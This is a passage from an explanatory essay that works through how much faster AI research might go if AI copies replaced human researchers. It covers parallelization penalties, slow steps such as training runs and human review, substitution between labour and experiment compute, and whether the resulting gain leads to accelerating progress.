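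Speed is harder to estimate, because a copy that thinks 20 times as fast as a person may not finish tasks 20 times as fast. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At the 230 tokens a second that AI 2027 expects in early 2027, such a task would take 7 to 72 minutes, making a copy 0.8 to 8 times as fast as a person. A copy working 24 hours a day instead of eight would do 2.5 to 25 times as much work per day as a person. The illustration's factor of 20 includes these longer hours and is near the top of that range.

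AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* avoids the ambiguity by defining speed in terms of finished tasks. Its "superhuman coder" is an AI that lets a company use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. Multiplying the two factors gives 900. Under the separate rule, with a lambda of 0.4, the gain is 117, close to the 126 in the illustration, because the higher speed makes up for most of the difference in the number of copies.

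The estimate also assumes that the AI researchers are as skilled as human ones. Forethought warns that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people, and the estimate would not apply until running costs had fallen a long way.

### Steps 1 and 2: the product and the penalty

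Without a parallelization penalty, 100 times as many researchers working 20 times as fast would do 2,000 times as much work. They would finish a year of the original laboratory's research in less than four and a half hours.

The next step is to apply lambda, either to the copies alone (the separate rule) or to copies and speed together (the pooled rule):

| Parallelization exponent (λ) | Separate rule: 20 × 100^λ | Pooled rule: 2,000^λ |
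|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 502 | 205 |
| 0.4 | 126 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 4.6 |

At a lambda of 0.4, the pooled gain of 21 is almost the same as the 20 that the original number of researchers would achieve through speed alone with no penalty. A forecaster who finds it implausible that the other 99 copies per person add almost nothing should use the separate rule or a higher lambda. The pooled gain at a lambda of 0.2 is even stranger because it is below 20, which means the laboratory would do better with fewer copies if speed carried no penalty.

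### Step 3: work that stays at its old speed

Suppose that 10 percent of the work runs at its old speed whatever the laboratory does. In a project that used to take a year, about 36 days would still go to things like waiting for training runs. The other 329 days would shrink to 16 hours at a lambda of 0.7 and to 2.6 days at 0.4. The whole project would then take 37 or 39 days, so the value of lambda would hardly matter.

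| Rule and exponent | All work speeds up | 1% stays at its old speed | 10% stays at its old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, λ = 0.7 | 502 | 84 | 9.8 |
| Separate, λ = 0.4 | 126 | 56 | 9.3 |
| Separate, λ = 0.2 | 50 | 34 | 8.5 |
| Pooled, λ = 0.7 | 205 | 67 | 9.6 |
| Pooled, λ = 0.4 | 21 | 17 | 7.0 |

If the slow share is 1 percent, lambda matters again, since the year's project takes 4.4 days at 0.7 and 6.5 days at 0.4. As a rough guide, the value of lambda is worth debating when the slow share is smaller than one divided by the gain from Step 2, or about 0.8 percent for a gain of 126.

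A slow share of 10 percent may be too low for projects that need a new model. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which is a quarter of a one-year project and would cap the gain at four. But labs can choose to shorten training. In an example from Forethought, researchers improve training efficiency 30-fold, then train a model with 10 times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Cutting the whole slow share to a third in this way would raise the gain from 9.8 to 28 at a lambda of 0.7, and from 9.3 to 25 at 0.4. That helps far more than the best possible improvement in coordination, but researchers would first have to find the 30-fold efficiency improvement.

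People may also remain part of the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called its shortage of human code reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Some human work would also grow with the AI workforce. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's safeguards screened more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. If a person had to spend ten minutes checking each blocked action, the work would take about 22 full-time staff. Ten times as many agents, each acting five times as fast, would require about 1,100. If a laboratory kept only 22 reviewers, this slow step would take 50 times as long.

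### Step 4: the same chips for experiments

Steps 1 to 3 assume that the copies have all the computing power they need for experiments. If the laboratory has only as many chips for experiments as before, the gain depends on how well thinking can replace them. The formula is the one that Whitfill and Wu use to combine labour and computing power, with computing power held at its old level:

gain = (a × E^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

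Here E is the gain from Step 2, a is the weight of labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table uses the separate rule and sets a to 0.5, as Davidson and Houlden assume. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^a.

| Substitution | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2.58) | 168 | 44 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 22 | 11 |
| Poor (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When substitution is poor, the gain cannot exceed 2, no matter how many copies the laboratory runs. At Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of σ (roughly zero), the laboratory would gain nothing from the switch.

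Lowering labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would also reduce the intermediate gain at a lambda of 0.7 from 22 to 6.5. Nobody has measured this weight for a laboratory staffed by AI, and it could differ from the share of spending that goes on people today.

Substitution would be easier if researchers could learn more from small experiments, and they may be able to. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how well a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering which new design will work at that size.

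The laboratory could also move chips from other uses to experiments. AI 2027 projects that the leading company will raise the share of its computing power spent on experiments from 6 percent in 2026 to 14 percent in early 2027 and 35 percent by the end of that year, while the share for serving customers falls by about half. With a fixed total stock of chips, going from 6 to 14 percent would give researchers 2.3 times as much experiment compute and raise the gain under poor substitution from 2.0 to 4.6. Going to 35 percent would raise it to about 11. The assumption that experiment compute stays fixed therefore needs as much justification as the elasticity.

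### Step 5: the range

The last calculation applies the slow share from Step 3 to the gains from Step 4:

| Substitution | 1% slow, λ = 0.7 | 1% slow, λ = 0.4 | 10% slow, λ = 0.7 | 10% slow, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2.58) | 63 | 31 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 18 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Poor (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In this case, research would go roughly 2 to 60 times as fast, or 6 to 18 times if thinking and computing power keep equal weight at a σ of 1. The substitution assumption changes the answer most, by a factor of more than 30 in the first column. Changing the slow share changes it by a factor of up to 7, and raising lambda from 0.4 to 0.7 changes it by a factor of 2 at most. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on how research depends on experiments.

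Lambda would matter more if the pooled rule were right. With intermediate substitution and 1 percent slow work, the pooled rule gives 13 at a lambda of 0.7, nearly three times the 4.4 it gives at 0.4.

The range leaves out changes in skill, which can matter more than everything in the tables. AI 2027 forecasts that its company's first 300,000 copies, which are superhuman only at coding, will make AI research 4 times as fast, and that the speed-up will reach 2,000 times by the end of 2027. Over those months, the number of copies doubles, their speed almost doubles, and the company gets about five times as many chips for experiments. At a lambda of 0.7, the extra copies and speed account for only a threefold gain, and the extra chips could at most multiply that by five. Most of the 500-fold rise has to come from AI systems that are better at research. For a forecaster who thinks copies will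 soon be much better than people, the worked estimate is a starting point, and the effect of skill needs a separate argument.

### Checks for a reviewer

Someone judging another person's estimate can work through the following:

- Find out what the estimate counts as one researcher. Multiplying Epoch AI's 7 million human-equivalent workers by a speed of 20 would count speed twice.
- Check whether speed refers to thinking or to finished work, and whether it includes nights and weekends. Confusing the two can change the speed by a factor of ten.
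- Identify the starting point. If AI tools have already made a laboratory's staff 1.8 times as fast as they would be unaided, a tenfold gain over unaided staff is only a 5.6-fold gain over today's pace.
- See whether lambda applies to speed as well as copies, and whether the evidence for it comes from increases anywhere near 100-fold. If lambda were 0.7 for the first tenfold increase in copies and 0.4 for the next, the separate rule would give 252 in Step 2.
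- Ask whether the evidence for lambda already includes waiting for slow steps or sharing scarce chips. If it does, Steps 3 and 4 count some of the same loss again.
- Ask for a list of the slow steps and how many days each takes. The list should say which steps people will still do and which would grow with the amount of work.
- Look for the elasticity, the weight of labour and the amount of computing power for experiments. An estimate that leaves them out has assumed that computing power grows with the workforce.
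- Check whether the gain applies to software alone or to AI progress as a whole. If half of progress comes from more computing power, and that half continues at its old pace, a tenfold gain in software makes AI progress as a whole 5.5 times as fast.
- Change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.

### Why the gain doesn't settle whether progress accelerates

A laboratory can replace its human researchers only once. Whether progress accelerates afterwards depends partly on beta, which none of the five steps uses.

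Suppose a laboratory gets a tenfold gain from the switch. Its software used to double in efficiency every six months, which is Forethought's rough estimate for recent progress, so the first doubling now takes about 18 days. The laboratory has a lambda of 0.4, a labour weight of 0.5 and a σ of 1, and it uses better software to run more copies. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(0.2 − β). With a beta of 0.1, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine months. A real laboratory would run into some limit before then.

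The other laboratory has a beta of 0.4, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. It slows to its old pace of one doubling every six months after about 17 doublings, which take about three years. By then its software would be more than 100,000 times as efficient, if that much improvement is possible.

Progress can also accelerate after a small initial gain. If the laboratory with a beta of 0.1 had a gain of only 2, its first doubling would take three months, and each later doubling would still take 7 percent less time than the one before. The equation would reach infinity after about 3.7 years instead of nine months.

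The assumptions behind an initial gain can still help predict later progress. With 10 percent of the work at its old speed and a lambda of 0.7, the gain of 9.8 is close to the maximum of 10, and doubling the number of copies would raise it only to 9.9. Whatever its beta, the laboratory could not keep accelerating by adding copies unless it also shortened the slow step. A laboratory that got the same 9.8-fold gain with no slow steps could still speed up much more by adding copies.
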